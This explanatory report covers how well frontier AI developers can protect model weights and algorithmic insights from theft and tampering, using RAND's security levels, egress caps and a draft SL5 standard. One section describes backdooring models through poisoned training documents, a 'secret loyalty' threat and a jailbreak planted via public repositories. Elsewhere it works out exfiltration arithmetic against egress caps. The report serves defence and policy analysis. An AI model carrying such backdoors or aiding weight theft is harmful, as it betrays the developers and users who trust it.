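# How well frontier AI developers could withstand determined attackers, and how anyone can tell

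## What lab security protects and what "robust" would mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A finished model is a set of files. Anyone who copies the right files can run the model without its developer, and criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to try. This report covers whether a determined attacker could steal a frontier developer's models, and how anyone would know.

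The latest public evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, relayed by Daily Sabah in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to the report, security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. To interpret that rating, a reader needs to know what is being protected and from whom.

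### What an attacker might want

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the scale, focuses on this one asset. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, told the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that the weights bring together everything expensive about a model. He cited estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Training data and research add to those costs, and a thief who takes the weights avoids them all. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a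 token is a fragment of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A developer cannot recall stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password or cancel a customer's access key. Copied weights keep working on the thief's machines, further copies cost almost nothing, and no one can check that every copy is gone. The developer can monitor users, filter dangerous requests and close accounts only on its own service. On the thief's server none of these protections apply, and the thief can retrain the model at will. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked".

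Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to them. They include ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run (such as using people's ratings of its answers to steer it), and running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. Unlike weights, insights can't be confined to a few guarded servers, because they are also in documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. This is true of even very valuable insights. Someone could explain the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, in a casual conversation, though it is among the most valuable ideas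 in the field.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight may improve several generations of models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang could run a stolen model but could do little with a training recipe except sell it. A state with its own AI industry might well prefer the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, two years of other people's insights are equivalent to an eightfold increase in hardware, although at that pace any one insight becomes outdated fairly soon.

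Training code is the software that turns data and computing power into weights. A full training pipeline may be tens of thousands of lines long, which is too much to memorise but small enough to copy easily, and the people who work on it have copies of parts of it on their machines. Developers also hold training data and records of their users' conversations, which matter a good deal to the people concerned but have less effect on who can field a frontier model.

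### Theft and tampering

An attacker may want to change a model instead of copying it. Information security has three aims: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or systems without authority) and availability (the service keeps running). Stealing weights or insights breaks confidentiality, which is almost all that the two RAND studies cover. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, address integrity. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a political slant. A worse form is a backdoor, in which a trigger, perhaps a phrase, switches on harmful behaviour that otherwise stays hidden. The worst form would be what they call a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. They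 judged the models of the time incapable of secret loyalty but thought it might be possible soon.

Unlike a thief, who has to get data out, someone tampering with a model has to get data in, and may never need to enter the developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator created a way round the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories from which it learnt. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed did not grow with model size across that range, but frontier models are much larger, so the result is only suggestive. Capping outgoing traffic can do a lot to prevent the theft of a very large file, but it does not stop poisoned documents from coming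 in.

Tampering is also harder to detect once it has succeeded, at least when the attacker aims at subversion. Sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's narrow sense tends to show up in performance tests, but subversion may not. A reviewer can compare two versions of an ordinary program and see which lines changed, whereas a model's behaviour emerges from training, so there are no equivalent lines to check. Theft leaves the developer's own model working as before and creates danger through the second copy, while subversion exposes every customer who trusts the original. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* lists both theft and sabotage as motives of the Chinese state, so one attacker may want both. A developer could therefore guard its weights very well and still ship a model that someone else had altered, and no rating for weight security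 would reveal the alteration.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, based on the resources a single operation can draw on. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should thwart it. The table condenses the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

| Attacker class | Comparable team | Time and budget for the operation | What it starts with | Matching defence |
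|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1 "can likely thwart" amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million (for the outside team) | Major attack infrastructure and no access; the insider has significant access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
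| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them |

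RAND writes that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers listed for that level, but for the fifth it writes only that someone could plausibly make that claim.

Each budget covers one operation. RAND stresses that a state with a stock of hacking tools pays far less for its next attack than the tools cost to develop, so an intelligence service can do much more with $10 million than a newcomer can. RAND puts criminal gangs and resentful researchers together in OC3, though they have little in common, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The measures needed only partly overlap. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

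By these definitions, a developer at SL3 can expect to hold off a well-known ransomware gang or a disgruntled employee. It can't expect to hold off the routine operations of a leading intelligence agency, and the top states can carry out more than a hundred such operations a year. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A developer has a much harder job if its own government is ready to use state power against domestic companies.

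Operations of every class use the same broad routes. A remote attacker comes in over the network, perhaps by tricking an employee into revealing a password or by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, whether because of a grievance, a bribe or extortion, or because an attacker arranged for that person to get the job. A supply-chain attack goes through an outside supplier or component, such as a vendor with access to the developer's information or an open-source library in its code. Physical attacks include break-ins and planted devices; RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Real campaigns usually combine several routes, so excellent defences on one may only move the attacker to another.

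### Four things to fix

Calling a developer "robust" says nothing definite until the speaker has fixed the attacker, the asset, the period and the probability of success.

A definition with all four elements appears in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In a comment on the post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, one user argued that once AI makes AI research ten times faster, developers will want "state proof security (SL5)" for their weights. Soon afterwards, they will want the same protection for algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use of the models inside the company. Asked what that meant, the commenter said that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years.

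Another participant replied that no measures could deliver this. The two had different attackers in mind. The second took "top priority" to mean a top priority of the entire Chinese state, on a par with its survival. The first meant one of the three cyber attacks that China prioritised most in a given year, which is roughly OC5. Clearing this up brought them closer, but the sceptic still thought it unreasonable to expect two years' protection for a file in use. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, half-jokingly calls people with such views "security doomers". His essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* grants them that attackers need to succeed only once and have many possible ways in. It also cites a reported cost of about a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, so the top of RAND's scale is realistic. He thinks protection against such attackers is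 very hard, sometimes worth it, and more sensible for weights than for other things.

The period does more work in the formulation than it seems to. Take the middle of the range, an 85 per cent chance that the weights are safe after two years, and suppose that the risk stays the same from year to year. The chance of getting through one year is then the square root of 0.85, about 0.92, which leaves a risk of about 8 per cent a year. In general the risk over t years is

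1 − 0.85^(t/2)

and for five years this comes to about 33 per cent. At the ends of the commenter's range the five-year figure is 43 per cent (for 80 per cent resistance) and 23 per cent (for 90 per cent). Something that sounds like strong protection over two years is a one-in-three chance of theft over five.

The relevant period depends on the threat. If a model is dangerous in the wrong hands only while it is at the frontier, and it stays there for a year, the 8 per cent figure applies to that model. If the worry is that a rival state will obtain at least one frontier model during a decisive period of several years, the risk accumulates across successive models and the larger figure applies. The constant rate is a simplification, because attackers' tools and defences both improve, and models become more valuable to steal as they become more capable.

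A developer is less likely to withstand several attackers than one. If it has an 85 per cent chance of withstanding one state's effort over two years, its chance of withstanding two such efforts, if they are independent, is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. RAND's estimates of what attackers can do describe a single operation, and RAND similarly warns that many attempts make it more likely that one succeeds. A defence that stops 95 per cent of operations has about a 40 per cent chance of letting at least one through in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a failed one may teach the attacker something or alert the defender. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

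RAND's levels specify two of the four things, the attacker and the length of the attacker's effort. They give the probability only as a word, "likely" or "most", so the commenter's equation of SL5 with 80 to 90 per cent is a reasonable reading, but the figures are not in RAND's definition. The asset has to be stated separately, so "the lab is at level 3" is incomplete without saying what is protected at that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, use one set of levels for weights and another for insights, and say an organisation might reasonably pursue level 4 for weights while keeping to level 2 for insights.

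### Theft that nobody notices

A thief can copy a developer's weights and leave the original in place, so detecting a theft is a separate task from preventing one. Detection is most useful while the theft is still under way. Frontier weights take up terabytes and take time to move, so a defender who notices the traffic can cut it off. Later detection can't recover the weights, but the developer and its government can then prepare for someone to use the second copy. The theft of insights may leave nothing to detect, because people can pass them on in conversation without creating any network traffic.

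RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, the long and patient intrusions typical of state attackers, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed added that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Given the 33 per cent risk of theft over five years, suppose for illustration that one theft in three comes to light in that time. Five years without news of a theft would then lower the probability that one had happened only from 33 to about 25 per cent. If no thefts ever came to light, the probability would stay at 33 per cent.

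### Who can see the defences

Waiting for news of a theft reveals little about a developer's security, so people who want to judge it have to combine several kinds of evidence. They can analyse on paper what attackers can do and what would stop them, test single defences in experiments, and use a red team (people or AI agents with permission to attack) against the real systems. They can also study known breaches, read what developers publish about themselves, ask people who should know, and bring in outside reviewers.

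The value of evidence about a lab's security depends heavily on who provides it. Staff can look at the access logs, and they know which rules have exceptions and which projects are late. But their employer needs customers and governments to trust it, and many of them own shares in it, so they have reason to overstate its security. Confidentiality also limits what they may say. A security team that wants a bigger budget, however, has reason to emphasize the danger.

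Outsiders can speak more freely but see very little. Some of this is unavoidable. RAND accepts that developers hold information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", because a full description of the defences would help an attacker. Developers also do not publish their security levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate of the labs' levels because these were "not publicly stated anywhere". Even a published rule can be hard to assess from outside. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection of weights that its policy required for its more dangerous models. The standard no longer had to withstand theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*,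 a series of short posts on LessWrong, was not sure that it was, because nobody outside the company knew what share of the staff had such access. The change would be minor if only a handful of engineers had it, but if half the company did, the standard would now require much less protection against insiders.

Former staff could help here, since they have seen the systems and no longer answer to the employer, but their knowledge quickly goes out of date. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) had worked on security at Anthropic and left in 2022. By the time of the talk in February 2024, the security effort there had grown from two part-time people to a team of a few dozen and was about to double. The speaker added a note saying that the remarks about Anthropic reflected an outside understanding.

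## Analysis on paper of attack routes and required defences

An analyst without inside access to a developer can still study its security problem by listing the possible routes to its model weights, estimating which attackers could use each route, and working out what would block it. RAND's 2024 study did this, and people who rate the labs borrow its security levels, so their ratings can be no better founded than those levels.

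### How RAND arrived at its levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more had formerly worked at such companies. The rest were six national security officials, six prominent figures from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

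RAND used these sources to compile 38 attack vectors, each a way of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. One covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. The other four cover unusual kinds of access to data (for example, picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions), physical intrusion, supply chains, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real attack of that kind on a digital system. If it found none, it still included the vector if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened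 in secret.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes. Scores rise in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of success of up to 20 per cent to 5 for more than 80 per cent. The experts gave first estimates, commented on drafts and debated the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. Each published score is a rough "center of mass" of their opinions, not a calculated average. RAND disregarded opinions that documented attacks contradicted.

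The full table of scores in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* shows that stronger attackers have many more options. None of the 38 attack vectors gets the top score for amateurs (OC1) or lone professionals (OC2), but two do for criminal gangs and insiders (OC3), nine for routine state operations (OC4), and 20 for top-priority state operations (OC5). At OC5, all five human intelligence vectors get the top score, while defeating the encryption or authentication in an access control system gets only a 3. On these estimates, a leading intelligence agency would find it easier to recruit someone who has access than to defeat the encryption or authentication.

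RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 defences, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A 5 therefore does not mean an 80 per cent chance of stealing the weights from OpenAI. To estimate the risk to a frontier lab, a reader would need a matching table for a company with SL3 or SL4 defences, which RAND did not publish.

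RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. A defence against a vector enters at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds with the experts, to account for interactions between defences and the need for backups when one fails. It says it made these revisions in response to feedback, without a strict formula.

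### Zero-days as an example

For example, RAND scores the five classes of attacker 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 on finding and exploiting individual zero-days. These scores mean that an amateur has at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding this way, a lone professional 20 to 40 per cent, a capable gang 60 to 80 per cent, and either class of state operation more than 80 per cent.

RAND scores access to zero-days "at scale" as a separate vector, at 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The gap between gangs and states is wider here because a gang may well find one flaw, but a state can keep a stock and try another when the first fails. As evidence that such stocks are plausible, RAND cites OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, in which people reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years. RAND also gives examples of attackers who found flaws in other products years before anyone reported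 them.

Lone professionals score above 1 on individual zero-days, so the defences begin at SL2, with secure software development and constant attention to newly discovered flaws. At SL3 defenders have to assume that the attacker already has a zero-day, so they now try to limit the access any one flaw gives. RAND therefore calls for two independent layers of security. At SL4 the attacker may have many zero-days, so RAND calls for four layers and a security team that can find such flaws itself. At SL5 it calls for eight layers.

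RAND gives no figures for the chance of getting through each layer, but an illustration shows why the number of layers grows so fast. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer and the layers fail independently. The chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent for two layers, 6 per cent for four and 0.4 per cent for eight. If the attacker's chance at each layer is 80 per cent, the figures are 64, 41 and 17 per cent, so even eight layers can leave a substantial risk if the attacker is good enough.

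Real layers are also rarely independent. If one administrator's account controls three of them, or one supplier made them all, they may fail together. Each layer also protects only the route it blocks. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and gives the example of a second, less secure copy of the weights. An attacker who finds that copy does not need to get through the eight layers around the first.

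### What changes from SL3 to SL5

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, use inside the company, use by customers over the internet, and use on another organisation's premises. Its benchmark for each level is a list of measures that includes everything required at the levels below. The table shows some of the measures RAND adds at the top three levels.

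| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of the weights | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |
| Access to the weights | Only through software that makes copying hard; several people approve sensitive actions | Specialised hardware at every external interface; confidential computing | Supervised physical access for everyone; no way to recover a lost key |
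| Suppliers | Suppliers' security in proportion to the developer's own | Source-code audits of the hardware in devices; only approved applications run | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| People | Insider-threat programme | Occasional integrity tests of staff; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
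| Testing | An elite outside red team with access to designs and code | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies; trial attempts to take the weights | A proactive search for zero-days |
| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL3 mostly requires a company to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, programs that touch them, and ways to connect to them. A company can do this and still operate like a technology company. At SL4 the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Confidential computing becomes necessary at this level. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. In mid-2024 the experts overwhelmingly saw it as the strategic next step, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires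 for its most closely held secrets, and RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible".

Some attacks matter only from SL4 upwards. RAND counts eight vectors that score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and more than 1 for states, although its table shows nine. They include armed break-ins, reading emissions from equipment, getting an agent hired and pressuring the whole organisation. A developer could complete the SL3 list without any measure designed to stop these attacks. An insider-threat programme would give some protection against a planted employee, but RAND intended it more for people with grievances or debts than for a trained agent with years of state support.

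The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be cut to the low tens, while others called so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They found it easier to agree on which measures belonged on a list than on which mattered most. This makes it hard to judge a developer that has adopted most of a list, because the experts could not agree on how much the missing measures matter.

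### Why insights are harder to contain

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their extension of the framework to algorithmic insights. They found 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defined five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. They set out what an organisation would probably need to keep a given insight from a given class of attacker, but make no claim about which insights deserve protection.

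Weights are easier to protect than insights because they are very large and hardly anyone needs to read them. Researchers and customers can use a model by sending it questions and receiving answers, so a developer can keep the weights behind an interface that limits how much data can leave, without stopping their work. People can pass on insights in conversation, and researchers need to know them to build on them.

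Expert estimates suggest that amateurs have a better chance of obtaining insights through people than of obtaining weights that way. In the 2024 study, bribery and extortion score 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, who have little chance of corrupting someone with access to the weights. For insights, participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that human intelligence attacks, especially those exploiting weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, were highly feasible for every class of attacker. For example, an amateur who couldn't get a terabyte file out of a data centre could still overhear researchers talking at a conference.

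Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, so that each person, team and system has only the knowledge it needs. It becomes stricter at each level from the second upwards. At the third level they add formal data classification, an insider-threat programme, separate network segments and supplier checks, and they think frontier developers can probably start on all of these now. At the top two levels they include shielded and isolated workplaces, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect protecting this knowledge to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions apply to conversations and documents, which take up most of the working day.

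The two sets of levels also depend on each other. Weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an appropriate level of weight security as the foundation for any insight level. A developer that guarded its researchers' conversations but left its weights exposed would still give away some of its insights.

### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's benchmark for SL5 is a list of headings with short explanations, too general to build from. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn it into specifications. They wrote the draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The task force's technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information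 security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but this does not imply that they endorse the text.

The draft has 43 controls. Nearly all come from the US government's standard catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, and Thiergart and colleagues add guidance for AI. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, and relies on existing high-security standards and later drafts for most of the others that SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

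That schedule explains why buildings and chips come first. The standard requires the protected network to run inside rooms that meet an adapted version of the rules for US intelligence facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier shielded against radio emissions, with interlocking doors at every entrance. Windows and wireless devices are forbidden, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A company cannot quickly add such an enclosure to a data centre full of running machines.

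Chips take even longer, because manufacturers have to build the required protections into the silicon before they finalise a design. A lab that wants suitable chips in 2028 therefore has to influence its suppliers' designs years earlier. The draft requires AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer they are plugged into. Each chip must itself control what the host can read, and must block code that lacks a valid cryptographic signature. As of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host's processor for some of this protection, and that commercial security models excluded physical attacks.

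The design has an outer network with no connection to the internet, where researchers and AI systems can run experiments without full human review of the code. "Weight enclaves" inside this network hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and hardware caps the speed at which data can leave it. Even if an attacker defeats every other measure undetected, the cap should make extracting the weights too slow to be practical.

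RAND's experts had argued heatedly over such caps. Some called them extremely useful and almost free of side effects, and others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A rough calculation suggests that both sides could be right about different systems. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the defender wants theft to take at least two years, the cap must be about 32 kilobytes a second. At around four bytes per token, or fragment of text, that allows some 8,000 tokens a second, which might be enough for a research group that sends out only conclusions. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second needs 4 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could take the same weights in about six days.

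Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if a model is much larger than the output that has to leave. This may be true of the labs they mainly write for, whose models do AI research inside the company. They have not yet set any threshold. The cap also complicates training across several sites, because any transfer above the limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. They concede that such training may be infeasible.

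Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the draft. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also do not know whether anyone can build a reliable detector for poisoned data, so they require labs to isolate and screen incoming data with tools they consider insufficient against sophisticated attackers. In the current draft, a company's own security chief certifies that its buildings comply, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

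### Whether state-proof security is attainable

Pessimists think a commercial AI developer cannot protect itself from a determined state, or could do so only at a ruinous price. Three of their arguments are about software, hardware and the pace of research.

Frontier labs rely heavily on software they did not write, some of it maintained by volunteers. Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading labs depend on up to billions of lines of code. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows only software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source, and replacing the rest would take years. Replacement also creates a security risk, because a new internal tool has not had its flaws exposed by thousands of users, as a popular public library has. RAND advises companies at SL1 to rely on existing products because home-made ones tend to introduce more flaws than they remove. A company at SL5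 has more skill and money, but its new code would still lack a history of use.

The hardware argument is that some of the devices needed for defence do not exist. RAND wrote in 2024 that developers would need new devices, similar to the tamper-resistant modules that hold cryptographic keys but built for machine learning. The chip gaps that Thiergart and colleagues describe show that suppliers had not met this need by 2026.

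The argument about research is probably the hardest to answer, because it would apply even if the technology were ready. Nobody may write code interactively in a weight enclave, so researchers must submit even small changes for testing and signature before trying them. Safety research would suffer too, especially work on a model's internal workings, which needs direct access to the weights. Brundage points out that when he wrote, in early 2025, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company in that position could not accept security that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. He adds that requiring security clearances would exclude many of the non-citizens on whom American labs depend.

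Brundage accepts most of this but would narrow the goal to protecting the weights of the few models that matter most. He would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, since people can carry them in their heads. He argues that because the weights are large and few people need direct access to them, companies can protect them by letting only approved kinds of data through a data centre's cables. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one. That is easier than making theft impossible, but theft must become more expensive as training costs rise, and Brundage expected that a training run would soon cost more than the billion dollars reportedly spent on Stuxnet.

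He cites the private keys that underpin encrypted commerce on the internet as evidence that strong security can coexist with heavy use. Some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison only partly supports him, because such a key is tiny and can stay locked away most of the time, whereas the weights of a commercial model sit on many chips that serve customers all day. His other example, nuclear weapons, has the same weakness, as he partly admits. He says he has yet to see an argument that secure weights are impossible, which is fair, but that doesn't show that anyone can build the system at an acceptable cost.

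He thinks companies should not bear the whole cost themselves. He wants governments and philanthropists to fund confidential computing and well-documented, open-source designs for secure access to models, so that each lab doesn't have to solve the same problems on its own.

Nevo goes further and proposes a two-to-three-year national programme led by the White House. He argues that the market will underinvest in security, first because a company bears only part of the damage from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that do not. The programme would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and joint operations, such as quarterly attacks by US intelligence agencies and military cyber forces on important AI systems.

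Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, these sites could also secure a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale government-owned data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The programme would develop the tools for SL5 so that the country could use them if it had to, but Nevo does not ask companies to work under SL5 conditions straight away. He argues that this preparation would not in itself slow AI progress.

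Preparation answers part of the pessimists' case. The missing hardware needs money and time, and a government can supply the money. Preparation does much less about the slowdown in research, which begins the day a lab moves its work into the secure facility. A government could spread the slowdown across all domestic labs by imposing the same rules on them, but the rules would not bind foreign competitors. The software problem falls between these two, because Nevo's remedies (automated rewriting and formal proof that programs behave as intended) still need research before they can cover systems of this size.

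The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Brundage agrees with the pessimists that companies cannot afford to secure everything against everyone, and Nevo agrees that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. They still dispute whether a lab can do useful work with its best model through a very restricted connection. This may well be possible for a model that does research inside the company. Calculations based on the output cap make it look unlikely for a model that serves the public, and RAND's SL5 benchmark includes an exception to full isolation for production use.

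### What a completed checklist proves

A level on RAND's scale has two meanings. SL3 means that a system can likely thwart OC3 attackers, but people also use the term for the list of measures that RAND's experts expected to achieve this. An inspector can check whether the listed measures, such as an insider-threat programme, are in place, but can't check in the same way whether the system would thwart an attack.

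RAND describes its benchmarks as estimates of the minimum that a system at each security level would need, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that lacks many of the SL3 measures therefore probably cannot hold off OC3 attackers. Having all of them is good evidence of effort but weaker evidence that the developer could hold off those attackers, because the measures are only what a group of experts in 2024 thought was the minimum.

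RAND relied on judgement at every level to link its lists of defences to security outcomes. It built the lists from interviews and documents and did not test them against attackers. It could not have tested the SL5 list, because no such system existed. The judgements have the least support at the highest levels, because government specialists, who are the most likely to know what a leading intelligence agency can do, made up less than a fifth of the people interviewed. Each cell of the feasibility table also holds a single number, with no range to show how much opinions differed. The SL2 list is fairly trustworthy because the experts converged on it. The SL4 list is more of a midpoint between people who thought it excessive and people who thought it hopeless.

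RAND suspects that its estimates are too optimistic, since states probably have methods that none of the experts had heard of. It also notes that US intelligence assesses that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, despite that infrastructure's own security requirements.

The lists also go out of date. RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors, five of them specific to AI, as liable to change very rapidly. AI tools that strengthen weaker attackers would raise the scores of the lower classes, and by RAND's rule some defences would then move from SL4 down to SL3. A developer with every measure on the 2024 SL3 list could then no longer be able to stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

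## Experiments on single defences

RAND's experts relied on judgement to decide how much each defence would help. Researchers have since measured or modelled the effects of a few defences. Much of this work concerns confidential computing and caps on the data leaving a server.

### Capping outbound data

The draft SL5 standard requires an egress limit, which is a cap on outgoing data. The limit works because model weights are so large. The operator sets the cap a little above what legitimate work needs. A thief who stays under it needs a long time to copy out the weights, and one who tries to go faster creates unusual traffic that security systems can block.

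A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits. Sending it out takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. If the thief can first compress the file sixteenfold, the slower transfer takes about 6 days.

The delay helps only if the defender has some chance of noticing the theft. If that chance is 1 per cent a day, the thief has a 39 per cent chance of finishing the 93-day transfer unnoticed, but a 94 per cent chance of finishing the 6-day one. To bring the thief's chance back down to 39 per cent, the defender would have to lower the cap by a factor of 16 or raise the daily chance of detection to about 15 per cent. Extra copies of the weights can also shorten the transfer. If ten sites hold the same weights behind separate 1-megabit caps, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in about 9 days without compression.

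Anthropic has publicly described its own cap but has not disclosed the rate. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) calls the company's egress controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures it was introducing. By the company's account, the limits were not yet low enough to make theft before detection very difficult for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems, but it expected them to become so over time. Anthropic also reported that imposing a cap had required it to find out what data was leaving its systems, which immediately improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

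In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed the cap first among ten notable controls and wrote that it made large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. The cap was still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's second such report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cap is one of them. They also cannot tell whether a theft would take hours or months, because they don't know the rate or the number of sites.

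Anthropic has presented the cap as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its public safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them, mainly to find out how much they would reduce productivity. The argument over SL5 needs this experiment because the loss of research speed is the pessimists' hardest point to answer. But the roadmap gives no figure for the reduction, and Anthropic did not focus on the physical security that such an environment would need. It planned to deploy systems that run finished models in isolated environments soon.

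### How small a thief can make the weights

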